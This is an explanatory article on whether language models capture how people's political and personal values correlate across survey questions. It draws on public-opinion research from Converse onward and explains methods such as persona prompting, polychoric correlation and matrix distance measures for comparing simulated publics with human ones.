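# Do language models capture how people's values hang together across questions?

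## What does it mean for values to hang together?

Values are goals that guide people across many situations, and some matter more to a given person than others. *Testing Schwartz's Model of Cultural Value Orientations in Europe* (Dülmer, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) gives roughly this definition, with security, tradition, achievement and self-direction among its examples. A person's values hang together to the extent that knowing one of them, or one opinion that rests on them, helps in guessing the rest. The political scientist Converse called this constraint in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). In his example, a person who opposes expanding Social Security is probably a conservative, and probably opposes steeply progressive income taxes too. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer survey questions in the role of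 such a person. Each answer could look plausible even if the simulated person's opinions didn't hang together as real people's do.

Suppose people are asked whether the government should tax petrol more heavily to slow climate change, and whether it should spend more on veterans' health care. Half say yes to each question. We can't tell from this how many people said yes to both. The table shows three imaginary publics of 100 people, each with the same half-and-half split on both questions.

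| Public | Yes to both | Yes to petrol tax only | Yes to veterans' care only | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Loosely linked | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 0.4 |
| Locked together | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

In the unrelated public, knowing a person's view on the petrol tax doesn't help you guess their view on spending on veterans. In the loosely linked public, 35 of the 50 people who want the tax also want more spending on veterans, so guessing that someone who wants the tax also wants the spending is right 70% of the time instead of 50%. In the last public, that guess is always right.

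If a language model simulates the public and someone checks its answers one question at a time, the model gets a perfect score as long as half the simulated people support the petrol tax and half support veterans' care. It gets that score whichever of the three publics it has produced.

The same gap appears in real data. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, give an example using American adults' answers about two kinds of debt in September 2019. The share of people with both credit-card debt and a car loan cannot be larger than the share with the rarer debt, which was 40.6%. It also cannot be smaller than the amount by which the two shares together exceed 100%. They did not exceed 100% here, so the lower limit was zero. The true overlap was 28.0%. Someone who knew both shares and how each debt varied with owning investments, and who assumed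 that nothing else connected the two debts, would still have underestimated the overlap at 21.2%.

### The basic terms

A survey item is a question and its answer options. An item's marginal distribution is the share of people who choose each answer, regardless of how they answer other items.

Correlation measures how far two sets of answers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relation between them, and a negative value means that people who score high on one item tend to score low on the other. For two yes/no items the calculation is short. Let *p* and *q* be the shares who say yes to each item and *s* the share who say yes to both. If the answers were unrelated, *s* would equal *p* × *q*. The correlation is the departure from that figure, rescaled:

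*r* = (*s* − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

When both yes shares are one half, this reduces to 4*s* − 1, so the correlation for the loosely linked public is 4 × 0.35 − 1 = 0.4. When the yes shares differ, the correlation cannot reach 1. For example, if 50% say yes to one item and 20% to the other, it cannot exceed 0.5, even if everyone in the 20% is also in the 50%. A model that gets the yes shares wrong can get the correlation wrong for that reason alone.

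With more than two items, researchers compute the correlation for every pair and arrange the results in a square grid called the correlation matrix. A questionnaire of 20 items has 190 pairs. Together, these correlations make up the correlation structure of the answers. Correlations between items on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, are called cross-domain correlations. They are important here because two questions about climate policy will correlate simply because they are nearly the same question.

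Even the correlation matrix is only a summary. People can answer 20 yes/no questions in just over a million ways, and the 20 totals and 190 correlations do not determine how common each combination of answers is.

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a described person, such as a 60-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican. It can also describe a group. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to answer as Germans, as women, or as conservatives. The answers collected from many such prompts form a simulated public, which some papers call a silicon sample.

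The correlations between answers in a simulated public depend on which answers belong to the same simulated person. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) illustrates this with life satisfaction and happiness. A simulator that handles the two questions separately may produce the right number of satisfied people and the right number of happy people without making them the same people.

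### Correlations across what?

Every correlation is computed across a set of units that vary. In most surveys the units are people, but they can be countries, social groups, personas, or repeated runs of one model. Correlations across different units answer different questions, and sometimes they have opposite signs.

The classic demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 United States census to correlate foreign birth with illiteracy. Across individuals the correlation was +0.118, meaning immigrants were somewhat more likely than the native-born to be illiterate. Across the 48 states, using the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterates in each, it was −0.526, and across nine large regions it was −0.619. The sign reversed because immigrants lived disproportionately in places where illiteracy was low.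 Robinson argued that sociologists had been wrong to use group-level correlations like these as stand-ins for facts about individuals. He also showed that grouping tends to inflate a correlation even where it keeps the sign. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across regions.

The same problem arises in simulated publics. Suppose a model plays equal numbers of progressive and conservative personas. Each progressive persona has an 80% chance of saying yes to the petrol tax and an 80% chance of saying yes to veterans' care, while each conservative persona has a 20% chance of saying yes to each. The model answers the two questions in separate conversations, so neither answer can influence the other. Across all the personas, the two answers still have a correlation of 0.36, because progressive personas are more likely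 to say yes to both.

- Among the progressives alone it is 0, and likewise among the conservatives, because the two answers are independent draws.
- Across the whole simulated public it is 0.36. The share saying yes to both is the average of 0.8 × 0.8 and 0.2 × 0.2, which is 34%.
- Across the two group averages it is 1, since the group that scores higher on one question also scores higher on the other.

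All of these figures are correct and describe the same answers. Reporting only the last figure would make the personas' answers to different questions look very tightly linked, while studying only the progressives would reveal no structure.

Published studies differ in whether they measure this across individuals or across groups. Williams and colleagues draw 500 separate answers to each question for each group, so no simulated individual answers more than one question. They therefore compute average answers for ten groups and correlate those averages. Their matrix shows whether groups that lean one way on one question also lean a certain way on another. This is worth knowing, but it is quite different from Converse's idea of constraint, which concerns individuals. They note that the model could instead see its earlier answers before giving the next one, so that each run would produce a complete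 questionnaire from a single simulated respondent.

Research on values makes a similar split. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed one theory of ten basic values for individuals and another of seven cultural values for societies. Both arrange values in a circle where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Dülmer and colleagues assume that the two sets differ, and measure both from the same 21 questions in the European Social Survey. They use differences between people within a country for the individual values and differences between countries for the cultural ones.

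Individuals can also be too coarse a unit of analysis. People who favour abortion rights also tend to oppose the death penalty, but Grossmann, in *How we connect our political beliefs*, asks whether the two beliefs are connected within any one person, so that changing one would change the other. Answering that requires measuring the same person repeatedly, which makes the unit an occasion rather than a person. Brandt and Morgan (2021), in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems*, compared correlations between people with correlations within a person over time, using data from the Netherlands and the United States, and found that the two sometimes have opposite signs.

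For a language model, the nearest equivalent to repeated measurement is asking the same question many times. Model output is usually partly random, so a model with no persona may produce a yes in 60 runs out of 100. That result need not represent a public in which 60% of people agree. Wu and Xiao note that human data is ambiguous in the same way, because when each person has answered only once, a 60% share could come from stable differences between people or from everyone having a 60% chance of saying yes. In the second case, a person's answer would not help predict their answer next week, let alone their other opinions.

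### Simulating, predicting and having values

The question "Do language models capture how values hang together?" can mean at least three things, and discussions often shift between them.

The question can be about simulation. A researcher sets up many personas, collects their answers, and compares the correlations between those answers with the correlations in a human survey. The comparison is of patterns across all the personas, so no single persona has to match a real person.

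The question can be about prediction. The model receives some facts about a real person, perhaps one recorded answer, and has to predict that person's answers to other questions. Wu and Xiao use the debt example to distinguish this from simulation. A model predicting a real respondent's answer about car loans can use the answer that person gave about credit cards. To invent a respondent, it must first make up the credit-card answer and then base the car-loan answer on it, so any mistake in the first carries over into the second.

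Optimizing a model to predict individuals can make it worse at simulating a public, and vice versa. In the loosely linked public, the best possible predictor without more information predicts yes on the second question for everyone who wants the petrol tax and no for everyone else. It is right 70% of the time. But if a simulator fills in the second answer by the same rule, it produces 50 people who say yes to both questions and 50 who say no to both, so the correlation is 1 instead of 0.4. A faithful simulator assigns yes to a random 70% of the petrol-tax supporters and a random 30% of the opponents. That reproduces the public exactly, but each simulated answer matches the real person's only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So a high score for predicting individuals is weak evidence that a simulated public has the right structure, and a mediocre score doesn't show that the structure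 is wrong.

Finally, the question can be about the model's own values, the answers it gives when nobody has told it to be someone else. One model is in a sense one respondent, and a correlation can't be calculated from a single respondent, so researchers have to create variation by repeating the questions, rewording them, or comparing many models. They also have to decide what would count as coherence. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguishes political bias (a preference for particular policies) from a political worldview (a consistent orientation across subjects). A model could have a strong political bias without having much of a political worldview.

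A set of values can be coherent without following the human pattern. A model that rigidly applied one principle to every issue, from climate to veterans, would be very coherent but quite unlike most people. We also can't tell from a model's own values how well it would play the part of other people.

### Who needs the answer

Polling organisations have the most immediate interest. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) describes tests of synthetic surveys at the Pew Research Center, whose panel also supplied the debt figures above. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter) reports that Gallup is checking simulated responses from Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Some simulated figures have already reached the news. According to the New Statesman (2026), an Axios article cited a statistic that most people trust their doctors and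 nurses, without at first disclosing that it came from AI personas at the start-up Aaru. Only the marginal distribution matters for a figure like this. The correlation structure matters when someone uses the same simulated public to study who these trusting people are and what else they believe, or to sort respondents into types, as market researchers routinely do.

When developers set up a persona, the prompt states a few facts and the model fills in the rest. A developer who asks for a character that values tradition will also get that character's views on taxes, immigration and animal welfare, whether or not the developer thought about them. Those views depend on which opinions the model has learned to associate with each other.

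The same links matter for building AI systems that act on what people care about. Williams and colleagues place their work within pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI reflect the differing values of many groups instead of one average. Value learning means learning those values from people's answers, choices or behaviour. Nobody will answer a thousand questions, so a system with ten answers from a person must guess the rest from the links it assumes. In the loosely linked public, a system that assumed perfect links would guess wrong about 30 people in every 100 and have no reason to ask them.

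## How closely do people's values hang together?

Political opinions hang together loosely for most people and much more tightly for the few who follow politics closely. Converse argued this in 1964 from American surveys of the previous decade. Researchers have disputed ever since how much of the looseness comes from people themselves and how much from the survey questions.

### Where constraint comes from

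Converse defined constraint in terms of change as well as prediction. Two beliefs constrain each other in the first sense if changing one would push the person to adjust the other. He traced constraint to logic, psychology and social life, and thought logic mattered least.

Higher government spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget are logically incompatible. Yet American adults who wanted more welfare services were, if anything, more insistent on tax cuts than other adults. Logic only constrains beliefs that a person thinks about together. Converse cites an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered the propositions of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students without mentioning that they were connected. When the students filled it in again a week later, their answers were more consistent.

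Psychological constraint comes from broad premises, such as a belief in the survival of the fittest, from which many specific positions seem to follow. But similar outlooks have produced different sets of positions. The Shakers, an American sect, dressed plainly and withdrew from the wider world, as the Amish do. Yet the Amish shun much modern machinery, while the Shakers prized labour-saving devices and built a prototype of the washing machine.

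The remaining sources are social. People in similar positions in society share interests and information. A small number of politicians and thinkers also combine views into packages, which others adopt mostly whole. To adopt a package, people need to know which views go together, but not why. The views in a package can also separate and recombine. By the 1960s the campaign against alcohol seemed a natural cause for the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

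If people mostly learn constraint in this way, those who pay little attention to politics should show little of it.

### Candidates and voters

Converse compared two surveys from 1958, one of candidates for the US Congress and one of the national electorate. Both covered seven issues, from federal aid for schools to isolationism. The table gives the average strength of the links, ignoring their sign, on a rank-based scale where 0 means no association. (These coefficients are not the ordinary correlation, so they aren't directly comparable with figures from later studies.)

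| Pairs of questions | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One domestic, one foreign | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The candidates' views on domestic policy predicted their views on foreign policy slightly better than the public's views on one domestic issue predicted their views on another. Some links ran in opposite directions in the two groups. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to be internationalists (a coefficient of 0.35), while members of the public who favoured it tended slightly the other way (−0.17). Applying the newspapers' account of what liberals believed to ordinary voters would have given worse predictions for this pair than assuming no link at all.

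Ordinary voters did connect their answers to questions that were clearly about the same group of people. The coefficient between their views on school desegregation and on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing was 0.57, higher than for any pair among the seven issues. The candidates' coefficient for a similar pair was 0.31.

Interviews from 1956, in which people described the parties and candidates in their own words, help explain this. Converse classed 2.5% of the sample as ideologues, who relied on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative, and another 9% as near-ideologues, who mentioned such a scale but relied on it little. The largest group, 42%, judged the parties by what they would do for farmers, workers, business or some other group. Another 24% credited a party with good times, blamed it for bad ones, or cared about a single policy, and 22.5% said nothing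 about policy. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, but he also felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

### Answers that change between interviews

The same survey team asked the same people the same questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when chance alone would have produced 10 in 20. For members of Congress, Converse estimated 18 in 20. Oddly, people's first and second answers predicted their third answers equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have predicted the third better.

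Converse concluded that on any given issue most people either had a fixed opinion or answered at random. On a question about the role of private business in housing and electric power, this model fitted the data almost perfectly, and fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion. The model fitted somewhat less well on other issues, where he allowed for a small group who had really changed their minds. He later called the random answers "non-attitudes".

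Non-attitudes would weaken the correlations between questions. Suppose the public splits evenly on each of two yes/no questions. On each, 30% of people have a fixed view and the other 70% flip a coin every time they are asked. If everyone is asked the same question twice, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% give the same answer both times, which matches Converse's 13 in 20. Only people with fixed views on both questions can create a correlation between them. If having a view on one question is unrelated to having a view on the other, these people are 9% of the public, and the correlation can't exceed 0.09 however consistent they are.

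Converse found that different controversies engaged largely different people. Among people with real opinions on both issues in a pair, the correlation between those opinions was much closer to the correlation among congressional candidates.

### How much of this is measurement error?

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. In his model, people can have settled opinions, but vague questions and answer categories add random error each time they respond. He estimated this error and attributed nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data to it. He also pointed out that the candidates had answered reworded questions, which weakens the comparison between them and the public.

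The two explanations are hard to tell apart. If everybody in a public has a view but each answer misreports it 22.6% of the time, two answers from one person will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 65% of the time (0.774² + 0.226²). The public with coin-flippers has the same rate of agreement. A third interview doesn't help distinguish them, because in both publics 47.5% of people give the same answer all three times.

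Random error also hides links between questions. Call the reliability of a question the share of the variation in its answers that reflects settled views. If the errors on two questions are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If people's economic and moral views truly correlate at 0.5 and every question has a reliability of 0.4, pairing one economic question with one moral question gives an observed correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Averaging several questions on each subject lets the errors cancel, which brings the observed correlation closer to the true one. An average of *k* equally good questions, each with reliability *R*, has a reliability of *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

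| Questions averaged on each subject | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many survey questions within broad areas such as economic policy and moral issues. The averages were much more stable over time than answers to single questions. With enough questions, their stability approached that of party identification, which had always been far steadier than opinions on issues.

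This reply leaves much of Converse's case unanswered. The correction for error rescales a correlation, so it can't create a link where none exists or turn a negative one positive. Averaging answers to questions about the economy shows that people have a general economic outlook, but not that this outlook goes with any particular view of abortion or foreign aid. Averaging also cancels randomness whether it comes from a badly worded question or from a person with no opinion.

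Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, made this last point and then looked for a test that could separate the two. They used surveys that asked people where they stood on the issues and where the candidates or parties stood. Among 475 Americans interviewed in both 1972 and 1976, the correlation between a person's answers in the two years was 0.43 for a single economic question and 0.61 for an average of four. General political knowledge made only a modest difference to the four-question figure. Knowing which candidate was to the left of the other on these issues made a much larger difference. The correlation was 0.88 among people who got this right on all four issues in both years and 0.36 among people who got it right on none.

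If poor wording were the whole problem, it should have affected both groups. A question may be less vague to somebody who knows the debate behind it, but then the unreliability comes partly from the respondent, as Converse had said. Freeder and colleagues don't say whether knowing the parties' positions leads to stable views or the other way around, since people who care about an issue may learn the positions for that reason. They estimate that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

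### Engagement, party and ideology

The political scientist John Zaller proposed an explanation for the difference between engaged and unengaged people in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, people usually hold a mixture of considerations rather than a finished opinion, and they answer a survey question from whichever considerations come to mind. Someone who follows politics hears more messages from politicians and the media and knows enough to reject those that clash with their existing leanings, so their considerations end up mostly on one side.

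In a simplified version, each answer depends on one consideration drawn at random. A person with nine out of ten considerations on the same side gives the same answer twice 82% of the time. With six out of ten, the figure is 52%, barely above chance. The engaged person's answers to different questions are also consistent with each other, because the same leaning has filtered the considerations on each subject.

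Using the American National Election Studies, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) found in *Partisans without Constraint* that people's views on issues became substantially more correlated with their party and ideology between 1972 and 2004, but the correlations between their views on different issues stayed low and rose little. They suggest that the parties moved apart, which made it easier for voters to work out which one suited them. Wealthier and politically sophisticated voters, however, did become noticeably more consistent across issues.

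Simple arithmetic makes this combination less surprising. If party is the only thing connecting two issues, the correlation between the issues is the product of their correlations with party. When both correlations with party rise from 0.2 to 0.3, the correlation between the issues rises only from 0.04 to 0.09. This also helps to reconcile Baldassarri and Gelman with *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013), which argues that the link between party and issue positions had strengthened across most of the public, not just among activists.

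More recent American evidence suggests that constraint itself has risen. Kozlowski and Murphy (2021) revisited Baldassarri and Gelman's analysis with later surveys and found that the correlations between issues had grown since 2004. The Pew Research Center reported in 2014 that the share of Americans giving consistently liberal or consistently conservative answers to ten questions had risen from 10% in 1994 to 21%. About four-fifths of the public still gave less consistent answers.

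Americans' answers to single questions on unrelated subjects can now correlate strongly. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 American adults how far they agreed with 64 statements on many subjects. Correlations between pairs of statements ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. Wanting the government to prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with thinking that more guns are bad for society. The respondents were paid online volunteers and included 198 Democrats and 85 Republicans, so these figures may not hold for the whole country.

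Correlations can also show which beliefs are central. In *Belief Network Analysis* (2017), Boutyline and Vaisey treated each attitude in an American survey from 2000 as a point in a network, with stronger correlations as shorter connections. A belief is central if many of the shortest routes between other beliefs pass through it. They were testing a theory, associated with the linguist George Lakoff, that political opinions grow out of ideas about how to raise children. They found that parenting attitudes were peripheral and that whether people described themselves as liberal or conservative was at the centre.

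Boutyline and Vaisey then compared 44 demographic groups and found that the groups' beliefs differed in how tightly they were organised, but were organised around much the same things. By contrast, Baldassarri and Goldberg (2014), in *Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics*, had identified a sizeable group of Americans whose economic and moral views were each organised but did not line up in the usual liberal and conservative packages. A single correlation matrix for the whole population would mix this group's pattern with everyone else's. Centrality is also based on correlations between people, so it doesn't show what would change within one person.

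### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's circle of ten basic values gives a different reason for values to hang together: acting on one can help or hinder acting on another. In order around the circle, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), benevolence, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), which is next to self-direction. Power is roughly opposite universalism because someone who wants to dominate others can't easily treat everyone as an equal. Correlations should be most positive between neighbours, fall with distance around the circle, and be most negative between opposites.

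In the original cross-cultural test, *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), Schwartz had people in 20 countries rate 56 specific values as guiding principles in their lives. He then plotted the values so that those with highly correlated ratings were close together, and they mostly fell into the predicted regions. Schwartz and Boehnke (2004) ran a stricter statistical test on data from 10,857 people in 27 countries, which supported the circular order, though with unequal gaps between neighbours.

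The circle also predicts how values relate to other things, such as how religious people are. If religious people place especially high importance on tradition, they should place less importance on other values the further those values are from tradition in either direction around the circle. Schwartz and Huismans (1995) found roughly this pattern among followers of four Western religions. The more religious people were, the more they valued tradition and the less they valued hedonism, stimulation and self-direction.

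Some of the negative correlations come from the scoring. Many people rate nearly everything as important, so even opposed values can correlate positively in the raw ratings. Researchers therefore usually subtract each person's average rating to leave their relative priorities. If they do this with the ten value scores, each person's scores add up to zero. If the ten scores also vary equally across people, the average of their 45 correlations has to be −1/9, or about −0.11, even if people answered at random. The evidence for the theory is the order in which the correlations rise and fall, and the same applies when researchers test language models against the circle.

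### Political packages differ by country

The link between values and politics varies by country, even where values form a similar circle. Piurko, Schwartz and Davidov (2011) compared basic values with left–right identification in 20 countries, mostly in Europe. In most of them, people who prized universalism and benevolence leaned left, and people who prized conformity and tradition leaned right. In the post-communist countries, values explained little about whether people identified as left or right.

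The link between economic and cultural attitudes varies even more. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, studied 99 nations and found that economic and cultural conservatism correlated negatively more often than positively. Where the correlation was negative, people who wanted the state to protect them economically also tended to want traditional culture protected, while others preferred more freedom in both. The pattern Americans tend to assume, in which people who oppose redistribution are also conservative about abortion or homosexuality, was uncommon.

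Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, reached a similar result with a much larger collection of surveys. They combined 1,378 questions from many survey programmes and used the questions that several programmes shared to put 2.13 million people in 155 countries on common scales. They could calculate the correlation between social and economic positions within each of 96 countries, and the median was 0.01. A positive correlation means that social liberals tend to be on the economic left.

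| Country | Correlation between social and economic positions |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.54 |
| Canada | 0.48 |
| Netherlands | 0.37 |
| Sweden | 0.18 |
| Median of 96 countries | 0.01 |
| Hungary | −0.16 |

Only 24 of the 96 countries had a correlation above 0.1. Measurement error is unlikely to explain such weak correlations. Ibrahim and colleagues report overall reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.74 for the two scales, so error would shrink a correlation by a little over a quarter, which is too little to reduce a strong one to 0.01. Reliability may well be lower in some countries, though, and economic views are among the hardest to compare between regions. The study also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether constraint is rising worldwide.

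In ten countries where social and economic views had a clear positive correlation, it rose from 0.12 among the third of people least interested in politics to 0.28 among the most interested third. In the other countries, social and economic views were unrelated at every level of interest. This fits Converse's idea that people learn packages of views from political elites, since following politics closely won't teach people a package that their country's politicians don't offer.

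The relationship between demographics and values also varies across countries. In 36 of 39 sub-Saharan African countries, university-educated people are more hostile to elites than people with only primary schooling, but in 33 of 44 countries in Europe and Central Asia they are less hostile. Gaps between demographic groups are typically less than a quarter of the spread of opinion within a country, so a person's age, sex or income predicts only a small part of their position.

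### Countries are not large individuals

The best-known picture of how values vary around the world is Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's map of countries, based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. The map combines ten measures, including the importance of God, national pride, attitudes to abortion and homosexuality, trust in other people and willingness to sign petitions. Sweden is near the secular, self-expressive corner. As with Robinson's census figures, its position doesn't show that a Swede who is more secular than most Swedes will also be more trusting.

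In an earlier version of the map by Inglehart and Baker (2000), two dimensions captured about 70% of the variation in the ten items across countries, but well under half of it across individuals. Averaging over a thousand or more respondents cancels random error, just as averaging questions does, but it also removes real differences between people in the same country. Alemán and Woods (2016) analysed individuals within each country and found that the items formed coherent dimensions only in a small number of rich democracies. Welzel and Inglehart replied that the map describes societies, and that its axes can be valid for societies even if individuals don't organise their values that way.

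The figures from Ibrahim and colleagues show how far apart the two levels can be. They estimate that 38% of the worldwide variation in social liberalism lies between countries, compared with 9% for economic views. Put everyone in the world into one sample, and the correlation between the two would be

pooled correlation = 0.18 × (correlation between country averages) + 0.75 × (average correlation within countries)

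where 0.18 is √(0.38 × 0.09) and 0.75 is √(0.62 × 0.91). Even if the country averages lined up perfectly, the pooled correlation would be only 0.18 if there were no link inside countries. A model could therefore put every country in the right place on a map and still give the people within each country the wrong combinations of views.

### What a faithful model would have to match

To simulate people's answers faithfully, a model would have to link opinions on different subjects, but mostly weakly. An American persona who wants higher taxes on the rich should be more likely than average to support abortion rights, with plenty of exceptions. A Hungarian persona who wants more redistribution should be slightly more likely to be socially conservative. In countries where social and economic views go together, the link should be weaker among personas who ignore politics than among those who read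 about it every day.

How strongly a model's answers should correlate depends on what they are for. A simulated public that answers each question once, as in a survey, should match the raw human correlations, including the effect of random error. In the example of economic and moral views, that correlation is 0.2, so a simulated public that reached the true correlation of 0.5 on single questions would be too consistent. But a system that infers a particular person's values should use the true correlation and allow for the possibility that any one answer is partly noise.

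## How is the structure of a model's answers measured?

To measure the structure of a model's answers, researchers choose the units of analysis, ask the model the questions, build a correlation matrix from its answers, compare it with one built from human answers, and set baselines for what counts as a good match. Studies make these choices differently, which can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

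### Choosing the units

For a fair comparison, the model's correlations and the human ones should be calculated across the same kind of unit, such as individuals or groups. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) create one persona for each real respondent in three American surveys, so they compare the model with correlations across individuals. Williams and colleagues correlate ten group averages, which should be compared with correlations across human group averages.

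*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) uses no personas and counts each conversation with a model as one respondent. The conversations therefore don't represent different kinds of people, and their answers differ only because of randomness in the model's output. If the model always gave its most probable answer, every conversation would be identical and correlations between answers could not be calculated.

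Correlations are also noisier when there are fewer units. The correlation between two unrelated questions is typically about 0.33 away from zero across ten groups, compared with about 0.03 across a thousand people.

### Asking the questions

*SCBO* (2026) describes one question per prompt as the prevailing practice. The model sees the persona and a single question, answers, and starts afresh for the next one. To see what this does to the correlations, split the covariance (the correlation before rescaling) into two parts:

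covariance of two answers = covariance of the personas' average answers + average covariance within a persona

When the model answers each question separately, the second part is zero, so the answers can correlate only through what the prompt says about the person. When it answers the whole questionnaire in one session, each answer can also depend on earlier answers.

Suppose the prompt describes the respondent only as "an American adult", and the model answers yes to the petrol tax half the time and to veterans' care half the time. If the two questions are asked in separate sessions, the answers have a correlation of 0. If they are asked in the same session, the model might answer both as the same imagined person, supporting veterans' care 90% of the time after supporting the petrol tax but only 10% of the time after opposing it. The correlation is then 0.8. If the correlation among humans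 is 0.4, the model's correlation looks too low with the first method and too high with the second.

A model's answers can be strongly correlated even when each question is asked separately. In the earlier example of progressive and conservative personas, changing their chances of saying yes from 80% and 20% to 95% and 5% raises the correlation from 0.36 to 0.81.

Huang and colleagues trained one version of a model to answer survey questions separately and another to answer them in order, with its earlier answers in view. One test used questions about teachers' confidence in their own teaching, in countries that were not in the training data. The average error in Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers on a scale move together, was 0.77 for the separate version and 0.08 for the sequential one. These figures don't show whether alpha was too high or too low, but on an established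 scale an error as large as 0.77 almost certainly means that the separate answers were far too weakly related to each other. However, the sequential version matched the answers to individual questions less well in 11 of 12 comparisons. The two versions also differed in training, so the way of asking may not explain the whole gap.

Surveying people is more like the single session, since respondents remember what they have just said. But people already have opinions before the survey starts, while a model given a thin persona has to generate an opinion and then base later answers on it.

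Some methods fall in between. *SCBO* proposes putting several questions in each prompt, partly to avoid repeating the persona's description for every question. Answers can then influence each other only within the same prompt. If each prompt covers one subject, this will tend to strengthen correlations within subjects relative to those across subjects, regardless of what the model has learned about people.

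Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 68 questions about work to models playing Lithuanian employees. For five of the models, they compared asking everything in one call with splitting the questionnaire by instrument or into 12 short parts. Splitting it by instrument moved the models' average scores by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, and splitting it into 12 parts moved one model's by 1.26. They calculated their structural measures only for the single call, so the effect of splitting on correlations is unknown. Bang and colleagues asked two open models one question at a time but had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answer everything in one call. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most tightly linked answers of the three, but this could be due to either the model or the way they asked.

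### Building the matrix

Researchers code the answers as numbers before correlating them, so some questions can't be used. Williams and colleagues excluded 18 of their 193 questions because the options had no natural order. Researchers also have to drop any question that every persona answers identically, because no correlation can be calculated for it, although that uniformity is itself a failure of simulation.

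Ordinary correlation (Pearson's) treats the step from "disagree" to "neutral" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Its value also depends on how the answers are spread across the options. Polychoric correlation is designed to avoid both problems. It assumes that each ordered answer reflects an underlying opinion on a continuous scale, that these opinions follow a bell curve, and that people choose an option according to which cut-off points their opinion falls between. It then finds the correlation between the underlying opinions that best fits the observed combinations of answers.

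In the loosely linked public, where half say yes to each question, the ordinary correlation is 0.40 and the polychoric one is 0.59. If a more demanding wording cuts support for veterans' care from 50% to 20% while the underlying opinions stay the same, the ordinary correlation falls to 0.33 but the polychoric one stays at 0.59. The polychoric correlation is therefore useful when a model gets the share of yes answers wrong and the researcher wants to know whether it also gets the links between questions wrong.

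The method depends on the bell-curve assumption and becomes unstable when some combinations of answers never occur, which is likely with a very rigid model. Bang and colleagues tried both kinds of correlation on one survey, and the ranking of the simulation methods was almost identical with either one.

### Comparing two matrices

Suppose three pairs of questions have correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in people's answers. The same correlations are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in Model A's answers and all zero in Model B's.

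| | Humans | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Correlation with the human entries | – | 1 | undefined |
| Root-mean-square error | – | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Frobenius distance | – | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The correlation between the two matrices' entries shows whether the same pairs of questions have the stronger links in both. It ignores how strong the links are overall, so Model A gets a perfect score despite being far too rigid.

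Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures strength by taking the square root of the average squared difference between matching entries. By this measure, Model B, which has no structure, scores better than Model A, which has the right pattern. RMSE also doesn't show whether a model's links are too strong or too weak. Williams and colleagues therefore report it together with the correlation between entries.

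Frobenius distance is the square root of the *sum* of the squared differences, so it equals RMSE multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. (Some researchers count each pair twice, because it appears on both sides of the matrix's diagonal.) For the same RMSE, longer questionnaires give larger distances. Bang and colleagues found a distance of 1.10 between two human samples on a survey with 14 questions, and 0.26 on one with five. The corresponding RMSEs, 0.12 and 0.08, are much closer.

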